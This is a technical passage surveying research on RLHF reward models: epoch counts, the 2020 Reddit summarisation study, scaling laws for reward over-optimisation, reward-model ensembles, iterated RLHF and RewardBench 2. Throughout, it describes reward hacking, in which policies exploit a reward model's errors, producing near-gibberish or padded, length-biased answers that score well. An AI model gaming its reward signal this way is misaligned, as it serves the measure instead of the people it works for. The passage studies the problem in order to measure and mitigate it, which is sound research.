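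Heavy memorisation was uncommon, though. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the models gave most verdicts a high probability even without training on them, and that training made a large difference for only a few pairs.

### Testing the one-epoch rule

Many developers still follow InstructGPT's example. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) trained its SFT models for two epochs and its reward model for one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises "1 epoch only!" and warns that validation accuracy above 75% often means the reward model has overfitted to quirks of the annotation. The strongest warning is in *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on one of its language models, which describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when a reward model sees the same data a second time. The report gives no figures for the collapse, and the guide doesn't base its advice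 on an experiment of its own.

Some experiments suggest that more passes aren't always harmful. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for five epochs to study how the scores changed. They used three datasets (answers to general questions, answers to programming and other technical questions, and synthetic dialogues) and noted that accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't fall significantly even after five epochs. However, this remark is in an appendix, comes without numbers, and covers accuracy but not loss. For the reward models they used in PPO, they stopped training once held-out accuracy no longer improved, usually after one or two epochs.

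Their five-epoch runs also show how little some reward models memorise. For each training pair, they averaged the gap between the two answers' scores over epochs two to five. Most of the averages were close to zero, so even after several passes the models scored the two answers in most pairs about the same. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, including in most of the cases where the model scored the wrong answer much higher. More passes did not remove this reliance on length, and held-out accuracy stayed steady, so it did not reveal the problem.

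Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test in *RewardBench 2*. They trained 120 reward models with different starting models, data and settings, and scored them on the benchmark of the same name, where a reward model mostly has to pick the one right answer out of four. In an initial sweep, they compared one, two and three epochs. In the table, Tulu and Qwen are open language models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. The Tulu data consist of 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data consist of 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets.

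| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second pass over the Tulu data raised the Tulu-based model's score by about three points at the two lower learning rates, but at the highest rate each extra pass lowered it by about three. The gains in the last two rows are too small to mean much, since runs that Malik and her co-authors list with identical settings can differ by a point. The Qwen-based model's average stayed nearly constant after a second pass, but its score on questions with several acceptable answers rose from 47.5 to 62.4, while four of the benchmark's six parts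 got worse.

After dropping three epochs from most later experiments, the team picked the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data. Eight of these models had trained for two epochs and ten for one. This is good evidence against a universal one-epoch rule, but not evidence that two epochs are generally better. The benchmark, which contains new prompts with mostly verifiable answers, also measures something different from what Ouyang and colleagues measured. A reward model could improve on it while its loss on held-out preference data rose.

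The researchers then used some of the reward models for PPO and for best-of-16 sampling, and averaged the results over standard tests of the language model. One pair of reward models makes the comparison especially clear, because they share the same starting model, the Tulu data and the highest learning rate, and differ in the number of epochs:

| Epochs | Benchmark score | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
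|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |

The overtrained reward model did worse on the benchmark and lowered the best-of-16 sampling score by 3.5 points, but it lowered the PPO score by only half a point. PPO's starting SFT model had scored 54.1, so both reward models led to a clear improvement. At the lowest learning rate, reward models trained for two and three epochs led to PPO scores of 60.1 and 59.6. This supports the conclusion of Malik and colleagues that training a reward model for several epochs doesn't inherently hurt the final policy. But they report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, which would hide a later decline if a policy improved at first and then began to exploit the reward model's errors. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, policies trained with ordinary reward models did decline as PPO went on.

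### Conditions that favour more passes

The learning rate has the clearest effect. In the sweep, two passes at a rate of 0.000001 gave 60.1 points and one pass at 0.000003 gave 60.0, which suggests that a second pass helps partly by making up for a low learning rate in the first. At a high rate, the first pass may already have trained the model too far. This could explain part of Cohere's experience, since Cohere used a peak rate of 0.00004 for the first stage of training, twice the highest rate in the sweep. The comparison is rough, because the right learning rate also depends on the model and the batch size (Cohere's was 1,024).

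New comparisons seem to help more than repeated ones. For the Tulu-based model at a learning rate of 0.000003, a second pass over the Tulu data raised the benchmark score from 60.0 to 63.5. Adding the Skywork data and training once on everything raised it to 67.9, while processing fewer comparisons in total than two passes over the Tulu data. Data quality is part of the reason, since the Skywork set is smaller but did better than the Tulu set when each was used alone. Malik and colleagues also found that shrinking either dataset made the reward models worse. But they didn't vary dataset size and the number of epochs together, so their results don't establish how many comparisons a developer needs before a second pass is safe.

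Cleaner labels should make repetition safer, because there are fewer wrong verdicts to memorise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using three annotators per pair and discarding pairs on which fewer than 70% agree. With three people, this means keeping only unanimous verdicts. In the illustration with 84% labellers, the filter would keep about 60% of the pairs and cut the share of minority verdicts from 16% to under 1%. However, the remaining labels make the annotators look far more certain than they are. A reward model that fits these labels well will give the preferred response a probability of about 99%, like the model in the table whose loss was 0.75 on ordinary labels. In real data, the filter would also remove most of the difficult pairs.

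Soft labels let engineers keep those pairs. Cohere's engineers had an ensemble of reward models relabel about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, trained on them for one epoch, then trained on about 350,000 better ones. In the second stage, they based some labels on how strongly people had preferred an answer. They gave their most trusted comparisons a label of 0.999 and trusted ties a label of 0.5. With a label of 0.999, the best-fitting gap for a comparison is 6.9 points rather than infinite. This has the same purpose as iterative data smoothing, but the engineers didn't repeat the data, and they don't report whether softer labels would have made repeating it safe.

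Limiting how much of the network can change might also help, but it doesn't prevent memorisation. Singhal and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters, and saw no significant drop in accuracy over five epochs. Verhoeven and colleagues also used LoRA, but their reward models still memorised quirks of the datasets.

Outside language models, the advice can reverse. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), a study of agents that learn from both kinds of data, expects preferences to need more epochs than demonstrations. Its reward function learns to rank whole demonstrations above the agent's own behaviour, which is easy to learn and therefore easy to overfit, whereas preferences between short fragments are harder to fit. Training continues until the training loss stops improving much, up to 256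 epochs on the smallest data source. This reasoning doesn't apply to the comparison with SFT, because SFT teaches the model to reproduce demonstrations rather than rank them.

A developer can save a checkpoint after each epoch and choose among them, as in SFT, but the choice of held-out comparisons then matters a good deal. If they come from the same annotators and chatbots as the training data, a reward model that has memorised those chatbots' styles will still score well on them. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out whole groups of users or all the answers from particular models, which can reveal shortcuts that a random split would miss.

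## Summarising Reddit posts: a reward model that passed its tests and still misled training

A reward model can reach a respectable held-out accuracy by relying on cues such as length, so accuracy alone is a weak test. In their 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on a different kind of text and on summaries that people had deliberately improved. In addition, they trained several policies to increasing degrees against one reward model and asked people to judge the results. The reward models did well on nearly all the tests that used a fixed set of summaries, but the most heavily trained policies wrote near-gibberish.

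### The task and the labellers

Reddit is a discussion site whose users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The team kept about 123,000 posts, more than half of them from a forum for relationship advice, and trained its supervised models to reproduce the posters' summaries. Each model's summary could be at most 48 tokens long. The team counted a summary as good if it faithfully conveyed the post to someone who read only the summary.

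OpenAI's web account of the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, explains why the team took such care with its labellers. In an earlier project, labellers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the trained models were mediocre as a result. This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, held video calls with them and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers.

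The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Given the margins of error, these rates don't clearly differ, so the labellers were probably about as consistent as the people who wrote the instructions. This comparison tests whether the labellers applied the researchers' idea of a good summary. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers' verdicts would be a poor standard for tasks on which people disagree about what a model should do.

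The team released 64,832 comparisons, which it had collected in rounds. After each round it trained a new reward model and a new policy, and labellers then compared the new policy's summaries with others, including summaries by the supervised models and the original posters. The later reward models had therefore learned from some summaries by policies trained with reinforcement learning.

### Checks on fixed sets of summaries

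Validation accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points each time the team doubled the number of comparisons, and by about 1.8 points each time it doubled the size of the reward model. The team tested 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters. At those rates, going from the smallest dataset to the largest adds about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. The gains were steady, so the team had no sign that the reward model was close to its limit.

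The other checks gave these results for the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model:

| Check | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a labeller about two summaries of a news article | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Scores an improved summary above the original | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| The same, when the improvement shortened the summary | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Scores a correct summary above one with the roles reversed | 97.2% | not given |

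The news articles came from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style, and the reward model was not trained on any comparisons of news summaries. Its predictions still matched labellers' choices about as often as the labellers' choices matched each other.

For the second check, labellers made small edits to improve a summary, and a separate group compared the edited and original versions. Since the two versions differ in only a few words, a reward model can't do well just by recognising fluent style. The role-reversal check tests meaning more strictly. If a post says "my boyfriend forgot my birthday" (an invented example), the spoiled summary would say that the writer forgot the boyfriend's birthday. The words are almost the same and the length doesn't change, so the high score is good evidence that the reward model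 was using the content of the post.

The reward model undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. People chose the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. An appendix to the paper gives slightly different figures (76.2% for people and 66.0% for the reward model), which would make the gap 10 points instead of 14, but the bias towards length is clear in both.

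This bias also makes the overall result for edits look better than it should. Suppose a quarter of the edits shortened the summary. To reach 82.8% overall, the reward model would have to have chosen the edited version about 90% of the time on the remaining edits, compared with about 87% for people. It would have chosen edits that added words too often, and the two errors would have nearly cancelled out in the average. The team found the problem only because it looked at the shortening edits separately.

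### Training against the score until it failed

Stiennon and colleagues then trained a series of policies against one reward model, changing only β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. A lower β means heavier optimisation. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written. The difference between the reward model's scores for two summaries gives a predicted probability that labellers will prefer one to the other, so the team could plot the predicted and actual preference for each policy.

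With light optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries to the supervised model's, as the reward model predicted. With more optimisation, their preference rose less than predicted and then fell while the prediction kept rising, so a higher score eventually meant a summary they liked less.

OpenAI gives an example based on a post by a 28-year-old man who wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a profane plea to change some "policy" that the post never mentions. OpenAI concedes that such summaries still convey the rough gist. That may be partly why they scored well, since this one includes most of the post's main points, which the reward model may have learned to reward.

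The reward model in this experiment was an earlier version than the final ones, so the published checks don't exactly describe the model that failed. The final version might have withstood more optimisation before failing. The team used it to train its main policies with β at 0.05, and people liked the results. The experiment does show that a reward model good enough to improve a policy can also ruin one when only the strength of the penalty changes.

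Hand-written measures have the same problem. ROUGE, long the standard automatic measure in summarisation, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with feedback. When the team used best-of-N sampling to select summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward model.

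### Why the checks gave no safe limit

Each fixed check measures how often the reward model is right about a particular set of summaries. During training, however, the policy writes the summaries that the reward model scores, and it moves towards whatever scores well. The released comparisons contain at most about 130,000 different summaries, while each of the main PPO runs generated and scored a million. None of the checks in the table tested anything like "postponees". When a labeller is asked to improve a summary, or a researcher swaps two roles in it, the result is still readable.

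Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They collected answers that policies produced during RLHF and sorted them by whether every token was plausible in its context, judging by the reward model's training data. They then paired each answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt and tested whether the reward model picked the better one. It was right 75.9% of the time when every token was plausible, about the same as on its ordinary test set, but 58.1% of the time when at least one token was implausible. The share of answers with implausible tokens grew as training went on.

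At these two rates, the reward model judges correctly about 74% of the time when one in ten of the policy's answers is unfamiliar, and about 60% of the time when nine in ten are. Its score on the ordinary test set stays the same because the reward model hasn't changed. This experiment used a stronger reward model in place of human judges, as does much of the later research that fits curves to over-optimisation, so the percentages may not hold for people.

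A falling average is only part of the problem, because training doesn't sample the reward model's errors at random. When the reward model underrates a strange answer, the policy avoids it, which does little harm. But the policy learns to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates, so an error too rare to affect any test can still dominate training.

Suppose that one in a million of the supervised model's answers has some odd feature, and that the reward model overrates these answers by one point and scores everything else equally. A test set of several thousand summaries would probably contain none of them. Their share of the best policy's output under the KL penalty follows from the exp(r/β) formula. With β at 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000, and the odd answers make up about 2% of the output. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and they make up 99.8%.

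The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Real training is slower than in this example because PPO can't reinforce an answer until the policy has produced it. But the example shows why a developer can't choose a safe β from a test score. The safe value depends on how rare the worst overrated answers are and how much the reward model overrates them, and a developer can learn almost nothing about either from accuracy on ordinary summaries.

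Dai and colleagues point out that the KL penalty also doesn't account for where the reward model has data, because it only limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. A strict penalty can keep the policy from reaching better answers that the reward model could score accurately, while a loose one lets it reach answers that the reward model's training data don't cover. Their method lowers the estimated value only of tokens that those data don't support.

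OpenAI reported that the best summaries in the Reddit project had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the posters' own summaries. Beyond that point, predicted rewards were higher than those of almost any human-written summary, so the reward model could plausibly have become unreliable there. OpenAI found this point by having people judge summaries from a series of policies. It doesn't report whether the same percentile would mark the peak for another reward model or task, so the percentile may not be a usable limit elsewhere.

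### What the extra work gained

The method worked well when used in moderation. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback over the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. Labellers also rated overall quality on a seven-point scale. They gave the top score to 45% of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of those written by the posters.

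Length explains a minority of the improvement. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models trained on feedback wrote close to the 48-token limit, though that limit left them little room to exploit the preference. Labellers chose the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries over the posters' own 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length.

Singhal and colleagues later found a much larger effect in tasks that allow longer answers. They grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each band. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores at a given length. The share was 27% for synthetic dialogues and 53% for technical questions. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length. On WebGPT, its answers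 beat the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the learned reward model. The judges were simulated with language models, which may themselves favour long answers. The length bias that the shortening edits exposed in 2020 can evidently account for most of a policy's apparent improvement if nothing limits length.

### Costs and the missing baseline

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for most of a year. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and researchers spent more time checking quality. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that preference data of this kind costs at least $1.30 per comparison. At that price, the 64,832 comparisons would cost about $84,000, and doubling them for another 1.1 points of accuracy would cost as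 much again. The estimate comes from a different project that used crowdworkers, so it is probably low for OpenAI's closely supervised contractors.

Stiennon and colleagues did not train a supervised model on good example summaries collected at a similar cost, because they judged it too expensive, so the comparison with SFT is incomplete. The supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, and a model that imitated those summaries perfectly would be preferred to them only about half the time. The 43% is therefore not far below what imitating them could be expected to achieve. Some of the feedback models' advantage may come from the money and care that went into the labels rather than from comparisons and reinforcement learning.

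Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closer to a fair test. They divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons, using the Reddit data for one of their four tasks. Below about 1,000 examples, buying only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, mixtures that leaned towards comparisons did better. On summarisation, 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. The number of examples roughly reflects their cost here, since the published prices they cite are $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison.

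This moderately supports the view that comparisons are worth buying once a model has learned the basic task. It doesn't supply the baseline missing from the 2020 study, because the demonstrations were again the Reddit users' own summaries. Raghavendra and colleagues also trained with DPO instead of RLHF and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries, so their result bears on the value of comparisons as data, not on whether the more demanding RLHF procedure is worth using.

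Training on a small number of comparisons can even make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5 on samples of the Reddit comparisons, first by SFT on the preferred summaries and then by DPO. Before fine-tuning, its summaries beat the preferred ones in the test set 41% of the time. With 230 comparisons the rate fell to 20%, and it took about 6,000 to recover the original rate. Two other models, which could barely summarise before fine-tuning, showed no such drop.

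Comparisons that language models generated and judged cost about two cents each and led to better summaries than human comparisons at every budget tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. However, a language model also judged the final summaries, and its preferences may have been similar to those of the model that labelled the synthetic data. When two of the researchers judged 50 of the same summary comparisons, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

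## Replacing the human judge with a larger model to measure over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues had to pay people to judge every policy on their over-optimisation curve. If people prefer a policy's answers about half the time, measuring that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes around 2,500 comparisons. Measuring 20 policies for each of 10 reward models would take 500,000 comparisons, or $650,000 at the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimate.

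In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by simulating the human judge with a reward model. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the "gold" model, as the true quality of an answer. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already trained by SFT, wrote pairs of answers, and the answer in each pair that the gold model scored higher counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and they kept 10% for testing.

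The team then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons as if they were human ones. The training data included which answer won but not the gold scores. The team optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and had the gold model score the resulting answers. These scores did not influence the optimisation, but they let the researchers measure true quality at every step without paying human judges.

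### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. In best-of-N sampling, the divergence follows directly from N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

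This gives about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and 10 nats for N = 60,000 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). With the starting policy's average score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − bd)

PPO: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the team doubts that it holds near that point.

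Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). For PPO the slope is a − b log d − b. This is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the score is b · exp(a/b − 1).

Gao and colleagues plot their fitted coefficients without printing the values, so the coefficients in this example are only illustrative:

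| | Best-of-N (a = 0.8, b = 0.2) | PPO (a = 0.36, b = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2 | 7.4 |
| KL at the peak | 4 nats (N ≈ 150) | 55 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 4 | 20 |

With these numbers, raising N from 150 to 22,000 would lower the gold score from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the proxy score never falls as N increases.

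The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores. This limits how developers can use the result, because estimating a and b requires the true scores, and in a real project they have only the proxy's.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score eventually falls mainly because of answers unlike those the proxy learned from, the problem that Dai and colleagues later measured. Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise varies as much as the gold score. The gold score then rises half as much as the proxy's on average, but it never falls. The fall is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops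 being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues count overfitting as another case, in which the target is the score on a finite set of examples.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller b with both methods. For PPO, the coefficient a could be held constant across proxy sizes. The position of the PPO peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a small change in b moves it a long way. In the example above, lowering b from 0.12 to 0.10 moves the peak from 55 nats to 181 and raises the best gold score from 0.89 to 1.35. A small error in estimating b would therefore lead a developer to stop training far too early or too late.

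More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the coefficients followed a less clean trend than they did for proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Four epochs on 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one epoch, whereas one epoch on 8,000 comparisons did substantially better. The validation losses were 0.684, 0.686 and 0.655 respectively, where predicting even odds every time would give 0.693. The proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had barely learned anything, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a second pass over a larger dataset.

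Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxy reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through model size or amount of data. If this is true, the ordinary held-out test is more useful than the Reddit experiment suggests, at least for comparing reward models trained on the same judge's preferences.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. Gold scores for both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

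In these experiments, the KL penalty didn't change the gold score that policies had at a given distance from the starting model. A higher penalty coefficient β only made them stop moving away from it sooner, so it worked like early stopping. The penalised policies had higher proxy scores at a given distance, so the proxy overstated their quality by more. Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings, which could explain the disagreement.

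Distance is also a poor way to compare PPO with best-of-N. PPO moves much farther before reaching the same quality, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. In a plot of gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Using several reward models at once

If over-optimisation comes from answers that one reward model happens to overrate, a second reward model may not overrate them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. In some experiments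 they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose an odd answer gets scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, while an ordinary answer gets 1.5 from every proxy. The odd answer wins on the mean, by 2 to 1.5, but loses on the minimum, by 1 to 1.5. Its variance is 4, so subtracting half the variance from its mean leaves 0, and it loses to the ordinary answer, which has no variance and stays at 1.5.

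With 44-million-parameter proxies and N up to 12,500, all three ensembles achieved a higher final gold score than a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. The percentages slightly overstate the ensembles' advantage because they compare final scores, and a single proxy that has passed its peak would have scored higher at a smaller N.

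In PPO, taking the minimum or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) removed it with no notable loss of quality. With a single proxy and noisy labels, β had to be 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which lowered the gold score considerably.

Each proxy had trained for five epochs, and in the noisy experiments a quarter of its labels were wrong, so some of the benefit may come from cancelling out the effects of labels that individual proxies had memorised. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, since the lowest of five inflated scores is still inflated. Proxies that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons probably share many errors. The ensemble also requires training five reward models and running all of them during PPO.

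### Repeating the whole procedure

Gao and colleagues also used their PPO formula to estimate the gain from repeated rounds of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and optimising again. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, if their distances add up, and if a and b stay the same, the total is

k · (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Splitting a distance d into k rounds raises the gold score by bd log k compared with a single round. In the earlier PPO example, splitting a distance of 7.4 into four rounds would raise the score from 0.89 to 2.1. The team expected the formula to fail for very short rounds and left its assumptions for others to test.

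In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. They varied which comparisons the new proxy learned from, how they combined old and new proxies, and which policy each round started from. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

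The most reliable design trained each new proxy on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the SFT model each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the improvement levelled off after three, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. First-round policies had negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats from the starting model, whereas fourth-round policies still had positive scores at that distance.

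Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons worked less well than using all of them, but it still clearly beat the first round. The first round used the same amount of data, so the improvement must have come from comparing more relevant answers. The first round may have been unusually easy to beat, though, because its proxy had only 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do noticeably better than chance.

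The results also cast doubt on the assumption that distances and gains add up across rounds. That assumption fits best when each round continues from the last policy, but this approach performed worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that had over-optimised in an early round didn't recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this partly to the policy's answers becoming less varied, which leaves a narrower range for PPO to sample from. Each round lasted 6,000 PPO steps, long enough to go past the peak, so shorter rounds might have matched the formula more closely. But a developer would still need to know when to end each round.

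### Larger and newer models

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design to find out how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, a relationship for which Gao and colleagues had no clean formula. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained for one epoch on up to 300,000 comparisons. The team ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

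The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The difference between log M and √(log M) was not statistically significant for this proxy, but it was for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Returns diminish quickly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

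Aouad and colleagues also derive the formula from a simple model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), which is proportional to d, and that having only M comparisons also limits the gain, roughly in proportion to √(log M). The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

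In that model, however, comparing answers gives no information about any others. The experiment tested the proxies on new prompts with new answers, so all of their success came from generalising. The close fit is therefore stronger evidence for the formula as a description than for the explanation. The team also didn't train any policies, so the formula may not hold for PPO. Instead, they tested best-of-N and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to high-scoring answers in a fixed sample.

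### Errors the gold model shares with its proxies

All of these experiments measure how far a small network's scores differ from a larger one's. Gao and colleagues' main concern is that the gold model's scores may not match what people want. Reward models like the gold one matched the choices of InstructGPT's labellers only about 72% of the time, and disagreement among the labellers probably doesn't explain all of the mismatches.

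One of the paper's own examples contains such an error. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With N at 1,000, the winning answer was about a tornado and its gold score was −0.34, which looks like ordinary over-optimisation. But with N at 30,000, the winner was a long-winded answer about potholes damaging vehicles, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge, though most people would presumably prefer the sponge.

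When the gold model and a proxy make the same mistake, exploiting it looks like progress in the experiment. If both overrate long answers, for example, both scores rise as optimisation makes the answers longer, and the gold score peaks later than people would start to object. If the proxy were identical to the gold model, the experiment would show no over-optimisation however far the policy moved from its starting point, and however much people disliked the results.

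For this reason Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in the conference version of their paper, describe their measurements as a lower bound on over-optimisation. They expect to underestimate it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. That weakens their finding about proxy size, because a 3-billion-parameter proxy may look more robust than a tiny one partly because it can copy more of the gold model's mistakes. Their gold model and proxies also all came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues used different families for the two, which should reduce the number of shared mistakes, but networks trained on similar web text can still have similar biases.

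The best evidence that the simulated curves apply to people is the 2020 summarisation experiment, in which human preference also rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The experiment supports the general shape of the curves, but not particular values of a and b or the effects of proxy size and data.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues ran a test that falls between simulation and human judgement. As Lambert describes it, they split a preference dataset in two, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. A developer can run this check without a larger gold model, although each reward model gets only half the data. It detects errors that a reward model picks up from the particular comparisons in its half, for example by memorising them. But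 if the judges favoured long or flattering answers throughout the dataset, both reward models will learn the same bias, and the check will miss it because both scores will keep rising.

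## RewardBench 2: when a benchmark score predicts the trained model and when it does not

Before paying for a PPO run, developers usually test the reward model on a benchmark, a fixed public set of prompts and answers whose quality is already known. RewardBench 2, the benchmark behind the epoch experiments described earlier, takes about eight minutes to run on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model. Malik and colleagues also tested whether its scores predict how well a reward model works in use. The scores predicted the results of best-of-N sampling well, but they predicted PPO results only roughly, and some of the highest-scoring reward models led to the least improvement.

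### What the first RewardBench measured

The first RewardBench, which Lambert and others released in 2024, gives a reward model a prompt and two answers and counts how often the better answer gets the higher score. It covers ordinary chat, chat with deliberately misleading answers, safety, and reasoning about mathematics and code. It became the most widely used test of its kind, but it leaves little room for improvement, because guessing scores 50% and several of the reward models Malik's team trained scored close to 90%.

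The original RewardBench reused prompts from existing tests of language models. If a benchmark shares prompts with the tests that developers later run on the policy, its scores may predict those test results only because of the overlap. Malik and her co-authors also found that scores on the original benchmark and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the original.

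The team took about 70% of the new benchmark's prompts from unreleased chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. They checked that no prompt appeared in any of 20 common language model tests, and cut an initial set of about 3,000 prompts to 1,865.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | How the team established it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
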